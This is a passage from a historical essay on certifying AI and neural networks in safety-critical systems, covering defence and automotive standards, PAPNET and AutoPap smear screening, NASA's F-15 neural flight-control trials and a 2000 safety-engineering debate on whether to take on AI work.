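A larger network makes the mismatch worse. A network with ten inputs, 20 units in the middle and one output has 241 weights. The program needs a few more lines to repeat the sum for each unit and pass the result through a smooth curve. Two tests can still cover the whole program if one produces a warning and the other doesn't. Writing the weights into the program as constants would not help, because a single run would use them all.

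Expert systems can have the same problem. If programmers write the boiler rules as separate "if" statements, full coverage requires tests that use each rule, which is close to what Rushby wanted. If they store the rules as data for an inference engine, testers can cover all of the engine's code without checking what happens when the water is low.

DO-178B offers one alternative that suits a very small network. Developers may test every possible input if the component is simple and isolated enough. With 256 possible values for each reading, the pump unit's two readings have 65,536 combinations, which take about a minute to test at 1,000 a second. Someone still has to know the correct output for each combination. Ten inputs would have about 10²⁴ combinations, which would take about 38 million years to test even at a billion a second.

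### Defence: proof

The British Ministry of Defence relied more heavily on mathematical proof. It issued two interim standards on 5 April 1991. Defence Standard 00-56 covered hazard analysis and safety management for whole systems, and 00-55 covered the software in them. The ministry replaced the interim 00-56 with *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (1996) and the interim 00-55 with *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997). The 43 clauses of the new 00-55 cover subjects such as safety plans, audits and the duties of each team, and none is devoted to AI. According to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, the argument over these standards was mainly about formal methods.

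According to Chapman, the interim version of 00-55 required, among other things, a formal specification, formal proof of both the specification and the code, and verification and validation by fully independent people. Developers also had to analyse how information flowed through the program and how much time and memory it used. SHOLIS, which gives information about operating helicopters from ships, was the first system whose developers tried to meet all these requirements. It contained about 14,000 statements, far more than the programs in the proofs that Parnas had seen.

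A neural network would do well in some of these checks because it performs the same arithmetic every time, so engineers can easily work out its running time and memory use. An expert system may be harder to analyse because the number of rules that fire depends on the facts.

Proving that the pump program calculates its sum correctly would be easy too, but the proof would still hold with the weights swapped. A proof about the weights themselves is more useful. Suppose the specification requires a warning whenever vibration is at 1 and temperature is 0.7 or higher. The temperature weight is positive, so *s* is lowest in that range when the temperature is 0.7, where it equals 0.06. Because this is above zero, the unit meets the requirement at every higher temperature too. With the weights swapped, *s* is −0.15 at the same point and the proof fails.

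Proof can therefore catch a mistake that full code coverage misses, but only if somebody has written down the property to prove, which is Rushby's minimum competency. The calculation gets much harder with 241 weights of mixed signs, because the worst-case input is no longer obvious.

### Cars: software that adapts

Car makers had a more relaxed arrangement, based on voluntary guidelines. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), a British consortium that included Ford, Jaguar, Lotus and Rover, published them as *Development Guidelines For Vehicle Based Software* (1994). MISRA describes them as the first interpretation for the car industry of the principles behind IEC 61508, which was still in preparation. They remained voluntary when the International Organization for Standardization adopted them as a technical report, *Road vehicles* (2000).

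The topic in the guidelines closest to adaptive AI is "Optimization and adaptive control". It takes up less than a page in a chapter on design that also covers floating-point arithmetic and on-board diagnostics, and is separate from the short chapter on emerging technologies near the end. Adaptive control was thus an ordinary design subject for car engineers, which makes sense because engine controllers already adjusted themselves as parts wore out.

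How IEC 61508 applies to a network that retrains itself depends on whether each update counts as a modification to the software. After a modification, Part 3 highly recommends reverifying the changed module at every SIL. It also recommends revalidating the complete system at SIL 2, and highly recommends this at SIL 3 and 4. If each update is a modification, engineers would have to repeat this work every day for a network that retrains nightly.

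Developers could instead treat the numbers that change as data. Part 3 requires them to verify that adjustable parameters are protected against unreasonable values and unauthorised changes. For the autopilot whose factor *K* drifted from 2.0 to 3.1, they might allow values from 1.5 to 2.5, show that the aircraft is stable throughout that range, and make the program reject any value outside it. The controller could then adapt within limits an assessor had approved in advance.

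The same approach does not work well for a network. If the developers limited each weight of the pump unit to between 0.8 and 1.5, the program would accept the swapped weights, since both fall within those limits. Each number can be reasonable while the combination is wrong, so the limits have to apply to what the network does.

### Arguments for permission

A developer who wanted to use AI could still try to justify departing from the usual techniques. IEC 61508 and EN 50128 allow this for techniques rated NR (not recommended), and DO-178B lets applicants propose alternative methods if they explain them. The 61508 Association's later guide for assessors and developers, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, still permits alternatives that meet the spirit of the standard, as long as the assessor checks that they suit the safety integrity level (SIL).

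A good case for departing from the standard would show that the committee's reason for caution does not apply. The advice to discard faulty data makes sense only if the system can manage without it. An aircraft that loses a sensor in flight can't shut down as a boiler can, and a reasonable estimate of the missing reading may be safer than none. The developer would still need evidence that the estimates are good enough, and an assessor with no earlier cases for comparison might reject the argument.

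A note in the draft of part 3 also warns that selecting the recommended techniques does not by itself achieve the required integrity. Assessors are told to consider whether the developers fully understand their methods and whether those methods fit the problem. A developer could use this note to argue for a neural network. If engineers can't write exact rules for recognising a failing pump, hand-written rules may satisfy more of the tables than a neural network would but miss more failures.

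Another possibility was to give AI a job at a lower SIL. Suppose a boiler needs protection that fails at most once in 1,000 demands. A mechanical relief valve that fails once in 100 provides most of this. An AI monitor that fails once in ten, at the very bottom of SIL 1, could provide the rest:

1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

The committee did not recommend against AI at SIL 1, even for fault correction. By the 1993 arithmetic, 29 realistic demands without a failure would support the claim about the monitor with 95% confidence. But multiplying the failure probabilities of the valve and the monitor is valid only if the failures are independent. If the valve tends to freeze in cold weather and the monitor's training data includes no cold weather, both may fail at the same time.

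A developer could also leave AI in control and back it up with a conventional protective channel. Suppose an AI controller puts a chemical plant into a dangerous state once every two years, and society tolerates one accident in 1,000 years. The protective channel may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which is within SIL 2, and engineers can build it without AI. The controller's failure rate is too high even for SIL 1, so it is not a safety function and the tables of techniques do not apply to it.

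The evidence for such a controller is practical to collect. Six years of operation without a dangerous state would support the figure with 95% confidence, and ten plants running the same unchanged version could accumulate that time in about seven months. The protection must be independent of the controller. If both read the same temperature sensor, a fault in that sensor may give both a wrong reading. The plant also needs a safe state that the protection can put it into.

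The praise for AI in diverse channels suggests a different layout, in which AI is part of the protection. In a simple shutdown system, part 7 allows either of two versions to trigger a shutdown. If one version is conventional and the other uses AI, a poor AI version can't prevent the conventional one from acting. It can only cause needless shutdowns, which cost money and may create hazards of their own. A developer could therefore add AI without weakening the existing protection, and would need strong evidence about the AI only to claim that it improved that protection.

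The most far-reaching argument was that developers should not have to follow a prescribed method if they could show by other means that the system was safe. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's contents list, the 1997 version of 00-55 already required developers to produce a software safety case, but in addition to meeting its other requirements. If the safety case were enough by itself, developers would not have to trace a neural network's weights to requirements. The developer of a pump monitor could combine tests on separate data, proofs of a few vital properties, a novelty detector and a conventional shutdown, and explain how each makes up for weaknesses in the others.

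The Ministry of Defence later rewrote 00-56 along these lines, as *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) explains. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* (Menon, Hawkins and colleagues) describes a later version's requirement for a structured argument, with diverse evidence, that a system is safe for a defined purpose in a defined environment. A network's developer could hardly meet this requirement with test results alone, and would have to define the environment, including whether the pump has to work in frost.

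This freedom made the assessor's job harder, because no list showed how much evidence was enough. The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete in April 2005 and expected 00-56 to provide the software guidance instead. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), that guidance proved elusive, people kept downloading the old standard, and the ministry decided to bring it back.

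## 1995 to 2001: trials and products, and the roles AI was allowed

Developers who had no full safety argument for an AI system could still get it into use by letting it advise and leaving the decision to a person. Paulo Lisboa surveyed neural networks in safety-related work for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which published the survey as report 327 of 2001. Kurd and Kelly cited the survey in *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks* and named medicine, industrial processes and defence as typical fields. They said neural networks were restricted to advisory roles because there was no convincing safety argument for them.

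The restriction did not last. A much later HSE report drew on about 250 cases of AI, and Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* lists the control of vehicles, robots and process plant among the report's four areas of use. Even around 2000, "advisory" covered both a program whose suggestion a doctor could take time to weigh and a machine that chose the only cells a laboratory worker would look at. NASA went further in one experiment and let a neural network supply numbers to the flight controls of a fighter aircraft.

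### Medical advice that takes account of hazards

John Fox and Subrata Das described the most careful kind of adviser in their book *Safe and Sound* (2000). They worked in a cancer research institute, and their systems were safety-critical because they were being built for the care of real patients, as Fox (2001) explained in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*. They wanted design tools with a mathematical basis that could give some guarantee of quality, so they chose logic programming, in which a program consists of logical statements and the computer works out what follows from them. They developed PROforma, a language for specifying systems that make decisions and plan care, and software for designing and testing those systems. One of the three parts of *Safe and Sound* covers safety and hazard management.

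Suppose the most effective drug for a tumour can damage the kidneys. An advisory system whose rules cover only the choice of drug will recommend it even for a patient with weak kidneys. If the system also holds the statements "this drug can damage the kidneys" and "this patient's kidneys are weak", it can derive the hazard before anyone gives the drug. It can then suggest a lower dose, a different drug or extra blood tests, and the doctor can see which hazard prompted the suggestion.

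The system has to compare one hazard with another, because a rule that blocked the drug, as ELEKTRA's rules blocked train movements, could conflict with a rule against leaving a fast-growing tumour untreated. If no other drug works, the two rules together forbid every option. Comparing hazards takes more medical knowledge than listing forbidden actions and gives an assessor more to check.

Like a proof, such a system can't reveal a hazard that nobody wrote down, and a doctor who is used to its warnings may assume that no warning means no danger. Fox and Thomson (2002), in *Clinical decision support systems*, conceded that developers had so far paid more attention to whether their systems improved treatment than to whether the systems might cause harm.

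### PAPNET: a second look at normal smears

The best-documented neural network in medical use at the time examined cervical smears, also called Pap tests. Laboratory workers called cytotechnologists search these slides of cells for signs of cancer or the changes that precede it. FDA Consumer (1996), the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), put the number of cells on a slide at 50,000 to 300,000, of which as few as a dozen may be abnormal. Laboratories missed abnormal cells about 30% of the time, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*. In Vivo's *Smear Campaign* (1996) recounts that reports of overworked staff led to a 1988 US law that limited each worker to 100 slides a day and made laboratories recheck a random 10% of the slides they had passed as normal.

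PAPNET, made by Neuromedical Systems, added another check:

1. A cytotechnologist searched the slide in the usual way and passed it as normal.
2. If a doctor, patient or insurer had asked for the extra test, the laboratory sent the slide to the company.
3. A computer that had learned from images of earlier slides scanned it and picked out the 128 cells or clusters most likely to be abnormal.
4. The company returned the slide with the images, and a cytotechnologist looked at them on a screen and decided whether the slide needed a new diagnosis.

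The manufacturer traced the technology to the detection of missiles for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the programme Parnas had refused to work on.

The FDA's advisory panel unanimously backed PAPNET in August 1995, but stressed that doctors must use it only to check diagnoses, not to make them. The agency approved it on 8 November. According to the FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996), the approval covered smears that a laboratory had already reported as negative, and laboratories had to continue all their other rechecks.

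This role resembles that of a safety bag, because PAPNET could influence the result in only one direction. It could prompt a second look at a "normal" smear, but it could not overturn a finding of cancer. If it missed abnormal cells, the patient was no worse off than without it, provided that everyone else worked as carefully as before.

The FDA reported that PAPNET caught 517 of 534 abnormal smears, or 97%, in one test. A safety function with that miss rate would be within the range for SIL 1. If people miss 30 of every 100 abnormal smears and PAPNET independently misses 3% of those, about one in 100 gets past both. The true figure is probably higher, because a smear that a trained person has already passed is likely to be harder than average. Ernest Knesel, who ran a competing project at Roche, said, "If cells are hard for people to see, machines won't see them either." In Vivo noted that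 computers, like people, had trouble with cells in dense clusters.

A second study is more useful to an assessor because it used smears that people had actually passed. Koss, Sherman and colleagues (1997), in *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears*, collected 487 negative smears from the files of ten laboratories, taken from 228 women who were later found to have cancer or advanced precancerous changes. With PAPNET's help, reviewers found missed abnormalities in the smears of 72 women, or 32%. The number falls to 44 women, or 19%, if the debatable categories of "undetermined significance" are left out.

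Neither percentage measures how often PAPNET itself fails. PAPNET may have overlooked abnormal cells in the smears of the other 156 women, or those smears may have contained none, since a doctor taking a sample can miss the diseased area.

Koss and colleagues also ran PAPNET on 9,666 ordinary negative smears and found definite precancerous changes in 127 (1.3%). They calculated that this was 5.1 times the yield of the laboratories' usual rechecks. According to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, the FDA had allowed the company in October 1996 to advertise that PAPNET would find at least 7.1 times as many missed cases as manual re-examination.

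Such multiples are hard to judge without knowing how many errors there are to find. *Studies show mixed results for Papnet* (1998) describes a test by Timothy O'Leary and colleagues on 5,478 smears from US Air Force personnel and their families. PAPNET marked 1,614 for further review, and experts changed the diagnosis of six, or one in 269, all to categories of undetermined significance. Each extra finding cost between $5,825 and $33,781.

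The six changed diagnoses are about 0.1% of the smears, a twelfth of the rate that Koss and colleagues reported for definite changes alone. The two groups of women may have differed in how much disease they had, and the original readers may have differed in how much they missed. A laboratory would have to measure its own errors to know which figure applied to it, just as an engineer needs to know the operational profile before using someone else's test results.

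O'Leary's team thought that testing more women would save more lives for the money. More accurate slide reading could not help women who were not tested, and the College of American Pathologists had estimated that 80% to 85% of American women who died of cervical cancer had gone five years or more without a smear. The college also complained to the FDA that the company's advertising exaggerated laboratory errors and might frighten women away from having smears.

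### When the computer chooses what people see

AutoPap and PAPNET, two systems in the same market, were given more authority in small steps. NeoPath's AutoPap sorted slides by statistical pattern recognition. The FDA first approved it in September 1995, to replace the random choice of slides for rechecking, and it was later allowed to do more. PAPNET was also allowed to do more in trials.

| Role | What a person examines | If the computer overlooks an abnormal smear |
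|---|---|---|
| PAPNET, approved 1995 | The whole slide first, then 128 images | The first reader's verdict stands |
| AutoPap, approved 1995 | Every slide once, and the computer's selection twice | That slide gets no second search |
| PAPNET as first reader, in trials | 128 images, and the slide only if they look suspicious | Nobody may ever search the slide |
| AutoPap, approved 1998 | Only the slides that the computer has not cleared | Nobody looks at the slide |

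AutoPap's first job, choosing which tenth of the slides to recheck, was unusually safe because even meaningless scores would have done no worse than a random choice. A random tenth contains, on average, a tenth of the missed cases. FDA Consumer reported that in a study of more than 4,000 slides, the tenth that AutoPap picked contained up to half of them. The main danger was that AutoPap might always give a low score to some kind of abnormality. Slides with that abnormality would then never be rechecked, whereas random selection would give each one a one-in-ten chance.

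In January 1998 an FDA panel voted 8–0 to recommend AutoPap for identifying slides that needed no human examination, as The Gray Sheet's *Neopath Autopap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* reported. The supporting trial covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, according to Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. In the trial, AutoPap missed fewer abnormal smears and raised fewer false alarms than standard practice at the time.

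AutoPap had gone from advising on slides to making the final decision on those it cleared. This is easier to accept than it would be in an aircraft because high-grade changes usually take 10 to 15 years to become cancer. Doctors recommended a smear at least every three years, so a woman normally has several chances of detection. If each test independently missed 30% of abnormal smears, the probability of three misses in a row would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. A blind spot in the software undermines this protection because it will probably cause the same mistake every time.

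Researchers also tried PAPNET as a first reader, with people searching the slide itself only when the 128 images looked suspicious. *Assessment of automated primary screening on PAPNET of cervical smears* (Bosanquet and colleagues, 1999) compared this with ordinary reading on 21,700 smears in a trial sponsored by the British National Health Service. Readers using PAPNET correctly identified 82% of the abnormal smears, and those using ordinary reading identified 83%. PAPNET reduced the average time per smear from 10.4 minutes to 3.9.

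These percentages probably overstate how well both methods performed. Independent experts reviewed 2,906 abnormal smears but only 298 negative ones, so they would rarely have found an abnormal smear that both methods had missed. Most of the smears were reviewed because somebody had already found them suspicious, which probably also explains why ordinary readers cleared only 42% of the smears that the experts judged negative, against 77% with PAPNET.

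In *A randomized crossover trial of PAPNET for primary cervical screening*, Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues (2004) had experts settle the 372 cases, out of 21,747, where the two methods disagreed. PAPNET found four more abnormal smears and raised two more false alarms. Either difference could easily be due to chance, and the data were consistent with PAPNET's detection rate being anywhere from about six percentage points lower to eight higher. A comparison of this kind can help a laboratory choose between methods, but it does not provide the absolute failure rate needed for a safety case, because nobody checks the smears that both methods passed.

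The US government's agency for health care research announced a Duke University review which found that the conventional test was still the most effective tool for women at average risk (AHCPR, 1999). The new systems might help to make it more accurate. The FDA gives 4 June 2009 as the date PAPNET was withdrawn from the list of approved devices.

### How advice moves risk to the reader

Rushby could report only folklore about whether people ignored advisory systems or relied on them completely. The smear trials gave some evidence on the related question of how well people do when they look only at the places a computer has selected. In the British trial, they did about as well as before in well under half the time.

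*Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)*, by Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, reported a worse result from a larger trial of later machines. The researchers had samples from 48,578 women read both manually and with machine assistance between 2006 and 2009. In the assisted reading, the machine chose parts of each slide for a person to examine. Assisted readers found 8% fewer cases of significant disease than people who searched the whole slide, and the researchers advised against using the method for first readings. The machine was formally an adviser because the person still made the diagnosis, but that person could not diagnose cells the machine had left out.

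A second check can also do harm by making the first reader less careful. Suppose a reader finds 70 of every 100 abnormal smears, and a weak computer check recovers a fifth of the other 30, for a total of 76. If the reader comes to rely on the computer and finds only 62.5, the check recovers 7.5 and the total is back to 70, so the laboratory is paying for no benefit. If the check instead recovers 70% of the missed smears, the total can't fall below 70 however careless the reader becomes.

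Koss and colleagues could not have detected this effect, because the original readers had examined the archived slides long before anyone ran them through PAPNET. Their study shows what PAPNET adds to the work of readers who don't expect it to be used. To learn how that expectation changes readers' work, researchers would have to follow laboratories for months or years after the system arrived.

False alarms can also lead people to dismiss correct warnings. At the rate in the Air Force test, a reader would see 268 marked slides that led to no change for every one that did. After hundreds of warnings that were nearly always false, the reader has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. Setting the threshold so that the computer marks fewer slides would save work but let more abnormal smears through. Leaving the decision to a person therefore can't solve this problem alone.

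Responsibility was also unclear. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Fox and Thomson (2003) found that nobody seemed to know whether developers or users should answer for bad advice, and that there was apparently no case law in the United States, Europe or anywhere else. In their 2002 paper, they expected courts to impose a duty of care on developers, covering design, development and use. ECRI, an American non-profit that assesses medical equipment, pointed out that doctors who learned of automated smear checks might worry about liability if they didn't mention them to patients.

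On this evidence, an advisory role removed risk in PAPNET's original use, where a person had already done the whole job and the computer could only prompt another look. Once people worked from the computer's selection, much of the risk and the blame shifted to them, but they could no longer find what the computer had missed. Questar, the sleep monitor, was closer to this second case. An assessor deciding how much evidence to demand would have learned more from watching people use such a system than from its description as an aid.

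### A neural network in the controls of an F-15

In the spring of 1999, NASA and Boeing gave a neural network more direct authority in a test aircraft, a modified F-15 fighter. They eventually wanted a control system that could help pilots land a damaged aircraft they could not otherwise control. NASA's *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* (2003) explains how the network fitted into the F-15's controls.

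A flight controller needs data on how the aircraft responds, such as how quickly the nose rises when a control surface moves by one degree. Engineers call these numbers stability and control derivatives. The network had learned them from wind-tunnel data before the flights, and during the flights it supplied the values for the current conditions. A conventional algorithm then solved a Riccati equation using these values to calculate the controller's gains, which determine how strongly it reacts to an error.

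A much simplified aircraft shows what could go wrong. Let *x* be an unwanted pitch angle and *u* the correction that the controller applies. Without any correction, the error grows at a rate of *ax* per second, and the correction adds *bu*. The controller sets *u* to −*Kx*. If the designers consider pitch errors and control movements equally undesirable, the Riccati equation gives

*K* = (*a* + √(*a*² + *b*²)) / *b*.

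For *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 1, *K* is 2. The error then changes at a rate of (0.75 − 2)*x*, or −1.25*x*, so it quickly dies away. Now suppose the network wrongly outputs −1 for *a*, the value for an aircraft that steadies itself. The algorithm correctly calculates the best gain for that aircraft, 0.41. But on the real aircraft, the error grows at 0.34*x* and doubles about every two seconds. The aircraft is out of control because one learned number is wrong, even though every line of code has worked as specified.

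The engineers introduced the network in stages. At first it received real flight data but sent its outputs only to recording instruments, so the engineers could examine those outputs before the network could move a control surface. They connected it to the controller only after this stage. The pilot could quickly switch from the experimental system back to the conventional one. In the simplified example, the switch would have to happen within a few seconds.

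The tests also covered a limited range of conditions. Flight International reported 15 flights over four weeks, the last on 23 April, at heights of 16,000 to 34,000 feet and speeds of Mach 0.6 to 1.2. The minimum height gave the pilot time to recover. The manoeuvres included simple "doublets", in which the pilot moves the stick one way and then the other to see how the aircraft reacts.

NASA judged that the system worked extremely well overall, though it overshot somewhat in pitch, and some pilots found it "a bit sloppy" by that aircraft's high standards. In its later account, NASA rated the handling as level one, the best grade. The engineers also showed that they could change the aircraft's handling by changing the target values.

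The network did not learn during these flights. Flight International wrote that the computer used the software to "relearn" how to fly the aircraft six times a second, but NASA's account describes a pre-trained network. The engineers only collected data for a separate learning network and analysed it after landing. The magazine may have meant the gains, which the controller did recalculate in flight. In safety assessors' terms, this was a fixed network inside a self-adjusting controller.

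Fifteen flights provide very little evidence about a failure rate. If each had lasted two hours, 30 hours without a dangerous failure would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one failure in ten hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure on an airliner is 100 million times lower. The trials could still be safe because safety depended almost entirely on the pilot and the conventional system, rather than on the network's reliability.

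That protection would be weaker in ordinary service. Test pilots in such a trial expect that the new system may misbehave. NASA also hoped to see the technology in airliners, where crews might be slower to suspect the controls after years of flying without trouble. Similarly, a person reading smears might come to trust a computer that is usually right.

The fallback would also be less useful in the network's intended role. The F-15 was undamaged, so the pilot could safely return to its conventional controls. But NASA wanted the network for aircraft that conventional controls could no longer manage, and switching back to those controls would then help little. The network itself would have to be reliable, in conditions that wind-tunnel data from an intact aircraft does not cover. NASA wanted it to learn in flight for that reason, but a network that learns is harder to test in advance.

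NASA approached that step slowly. In the summer of 2002, engineers were repeating some of the 1999 tests to reduce the risk of later flights, and they planned to fly new versions of the system in 2003 and 2004 (NASA, 2002). Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a later test of a network that did adapt in flight, in which the team abruptly changed the aircraft's stability to simulate a failure. A simulated failure leaves the aircraft intact, so the pilot can still fall back on conventional control, which may not be possible after real damage.

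## Autumn 2000: safety engineers debate whether to refuse AI

NASA could try a neural network in the controls of an F-15 because a test pilot was ready to switch it off. Consultants whose clients wanted AI in ordinary products usually had no such safeguard. At the end of September 2000, one of these consultants, Ken Frith (spelled Firth in some copies of the exchange), asked for help on the University of York's mailing list for safety engineers.

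Frith's company, Vega, advised clients who wanted to put anything from expert systems to neural networks into safety-related products. Its stock answer was "you don't", at least for safety-critical functions. But clients were increasingly pleading for the extra functions, and some wanted usefulness to come before safety. Frith wrote that the thought of applying formal proofs to such systems "leaves me cold". The only alternative he could see was black-box testing, and if a system kept learning, the results would apply only to the version tested. He feared that if safety engineers kept ignoring the problem, users would start ignoring them.

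The discussion ran until about 2 October. The participants included Bev Littlewood, who co-wrote one of the 1993 papers on testing. Harper, then a doctoral student at the University of the West of England, wrote his paper in reply to the whole exchange and quoted several of its messages.

### Refuse, or look at the whole system

Peter Ladkin doubted that anyone could verify an intelligent system. He wrote that no method for AI "even begins to approach" what verification means in formal methods. As he read the British Computer Society's code of practice, engineers had a professional duty to tell the customer when a contract asked for the impossible, and they need not accept it. If every safety analyst followed such a code, the customer would find nobody to do the work and would have to "give up, or face jail".

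How far this duty extends depends on what the customer wants, so Ladkin's argument is stronger against certain claims about AI than against AI itself. Nobody could honestly promise that a controller that keeps learning will fail less than once in a billion hours. But if a customer wants a fixed network that catches nine leaks out of ten, a few dozen realistic tests could support that claim, and an engineer who called it impossible would be wrong.

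Refusal also works only if nearly everyone refuses. Frith worried that customers would go ahead without the safety engineers, and the public would get a system that had received even less scrutiny.

Mike Ellims argued that embedded software creates hazards only when it interacts with the outside world, so engineers should study how its errors affect the complete system. One advantage of this approach is that engineers don't have to understand how the AI reaches its answers. They can assume the worst possible output and work out what would happen next. A program that can only set an office heater to between 18 and 24 degrees would cause some discomfort at worst. But a program that steers a car could turn it sharply into oncoming traffic, and the engineer again needs a way to show that this will almost never happen.

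### A shadow on Interstate 15

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, had ridden in a car that made such a turn. In August 1997 the National Automated Highway System Consortium, a group of American agencies, companies and universities, demonstrated self-driving vehicles on 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 north of San Diego, as The Auto Channel's *NAHSC* (1997) reported. According to Government Technology, the goal was to have automated highways in public use by 2020.

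Leveson's car was on a straight stretch with no other traffic when it suddenly turned left, and the safety driver had to grab the wheel. He explained that a shadow about four inches wide had confused the vision system. When the passengers asked about tunnels and bridges, they learned that the developers had not tackled that problem yet. Leveson wrote that the demonstration left out most of the difficult problems, including merging with ordinary traffic. *Automated Highways and the Free Agent Demonstration* lists "mixed automated and manual driving" among the functions shown, but that may not have included merging.

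One swerve is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but shadows are so common on roads that even a small chance of error matters. Suppose a motorway has a bridge every two kilometres and the vision system misreads one bridge shadow in 1,000. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would pass under 50 bridges an hour and swerve about once every 20 hours.

Leveson added that she had sat on the committee that later recommended the programme "be killed". The Transportation Research Board (1998) lists her as a member, and its magazine, TR News, confirms that the committee opposed continuing the programme. But the committee also praised the consortium as bold and innovative, and wanted the government to keep working with industry on automated vehicles. Her summary was accurate about the programme but could suggest that the committee had rejected automated driving altogether.

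### Remove it, isolate it or withdraw

For anyone who had to build AI into a system straight away, Harper combined the suggestions of Frith, Ellims, Ladkin and another engineer, Neil Hudson, into three steps:

1. Redesign the system so that it does not need AI.
2. If the customer will not allow that, isolate the AI or interlock it with components that contain none, using ordinary hazard analysis.
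3. If there is no reasonable way to do that, withdraw from the project, and cite the professional codes if the customer sues.

The San Diego vehicles show how the steps might work. *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) lists cameras, magnetic nails in the road and radar-reflecting strips as ways to keep a car in its lane. A designer following the first step could steer by the magnets instead of a camera.

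Under the second step, the designer could keep the camera and use the magnets to check it. If their readings of the car's position differed by more than 30 centimetres, a conventional controller would take over and stop the car. If the car had 90 centimetres to spare on each side and a mistake sent it sideways at one metre a second, the check would detect the mistake after 0.3 seconds, leaving 0.6 seconds to correct it.

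On a road without magnets or strips, no conventional component may be able to tell where the lane is. The safety driver was the interlock in Leveson's car, so a car with nobody at the wheel would not have that protection either. The advice would then be to withdraw. Harper also wanted developers to keep prototypes well away from the public and to think "long and hard" about, for example, trials of self-driving cars on public roads.

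The first step is sensible when a relay or a simple program can do the job. But sometimes the alternative to AI is a person who makes many mistakes, as in reading cervical smears, and removing the AI might make the service more dangerous. The three steps do not include comparing these risks.

### What a design method leaves out

Harper thought safety engineers had trouble with AI partly because they had spent 20 years on a different problem. He divided engineering knowledge into "design science", which covers how to write a specification and turn it into a working program without introducing errors, and "natural science", which covers how the world behaves and therefore what the program should do. Formal methods belong to design science, whereas "intelligent" and "safe" describe how a system behaves in its surroundings.

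His example was a paper by Leveson and colleagues on TCAS II, a system that warns airline pilots of possible collisions. About five pages were on how to model collision avoidance and about 20 were on the specification language. Harper called this a crude measure, and it is, since most pages of a paper about a language will naturally be on the language.

The distinction also applies to conventional software, but the designers of an ordinary flight controller can rely on well-tested physics. Harper thought the theory of intelligent behaviour was still immature. He wanted researchers to develop it, but warned them not to demand the kind of proof they expected of a program. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he argued that nobody can prove a theory about the world, and that people can only try to refute it and keep using it while it survives. Flight controllers still use Newton's laws even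 though Einstein's theory has superseded them.

Newton's laws are a demanding comparison, however, because engineers know how wrong they are. For an airliner flying at 250 metres a second, the relativistic correction is

*v*²/2*c*² = 250² / (2 × (3 × 10⁸)²) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹³,

or less than one part in a trillion. No theory of intelligent behaviour gave the size of its own errors like this. Harper asked the mailing list how many attempts at refutation a theory should survive before engineers relied on it, but he did not suggest an answer. He wanted a judgement about the quality of the theory and accepted that engineers would still need failure rates as well.

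John Fox had described a related problem in 1993. He wrote that every system is to some extent "open", because nobody can monitor its environment completely. MIRI, an American AI safety institute, quotes him in its 2013 article *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, which also cites Harper.

### A target that assumed a pilot

Harper's second explanation concerned the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. The calculation behind this limit counted only the tenth of fatal accidents that aircraft systems caused. From this, Harper inferred that the limit depended on a human pilot dealing with everything outside the aircraft, while the systems only carried out the pilot's commands. If a computer takes over the pilot's job, some accidents that used to count as human error become system failures.

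The old calculation suggests a new figure, though he did not propose one. The other nine tenths of fatal accidents, from human error, weather and the like, occur at a rate of 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. An automatic pilot with a fatal accident rate no higher than this would at least match the existing record for those causes. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take about 3.3 million flight hours without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate them in 11 years. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with the same confidence, the fleet would need 10,000 years.

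Regulators would have reasons to want more than this, because a fault in an automatic pilot is present in every aircraft that carries it, while a human pilot's mistake affects one flight. They would also have to certify the system before it carried passengers, but it would take years of passenger flights to find out whether the fleet met the target. Still, Harper had found a gap in the argument, and the 10⁻⁹ figure could not simply be applied to a machine that did the pilot's job.

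He pointed out that existing autopilots generated some commands themselves, which made them "intelligent" by one definition. He asked what it would mean for their safety cases if nobody could certify an intelligent system. One answer is that engineers had written an autopilot's rules by hand and a pilot could switch it off. This suggests the word "intelligent" was a poor guide to what an assessor should refuse.

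### The overrun at Warsaw

Harper also suspected that some systems could never reach 10⁻⁹, however well designed, because their surroundings can put them in danger even when every decision is correct. His example was a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993 and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died.

In Harper's account, the aircraft landed so fast that its wings were still producing a lot of lift, and its weight did not settle evenly on the wheels. The wheel brakes and the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, therefore did not work until too late. He thought it was correct for the system to delay them, because uneven braking could have sent the aircraft off the side of the runway, and the pilots could still have taken off again. He mainly blamed air traffic control for giving the pilots incorrect wind information.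 He admitted that he was relying partly on his memory of press reports, and invited corrections.

The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) blames the crew's decisions. The tower's wind data was out of date, but the cockpit displays showed the actual wind. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, against a limit of 10. The crew had heard three warnings of windshear, a sudden change in wind, and had switched off the weather radar. The commission thought they should have abandoned the landing and still could have.

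It also found that the aircraft's design had limited what the pilots could do. Each braking device had its own condition for working:

| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
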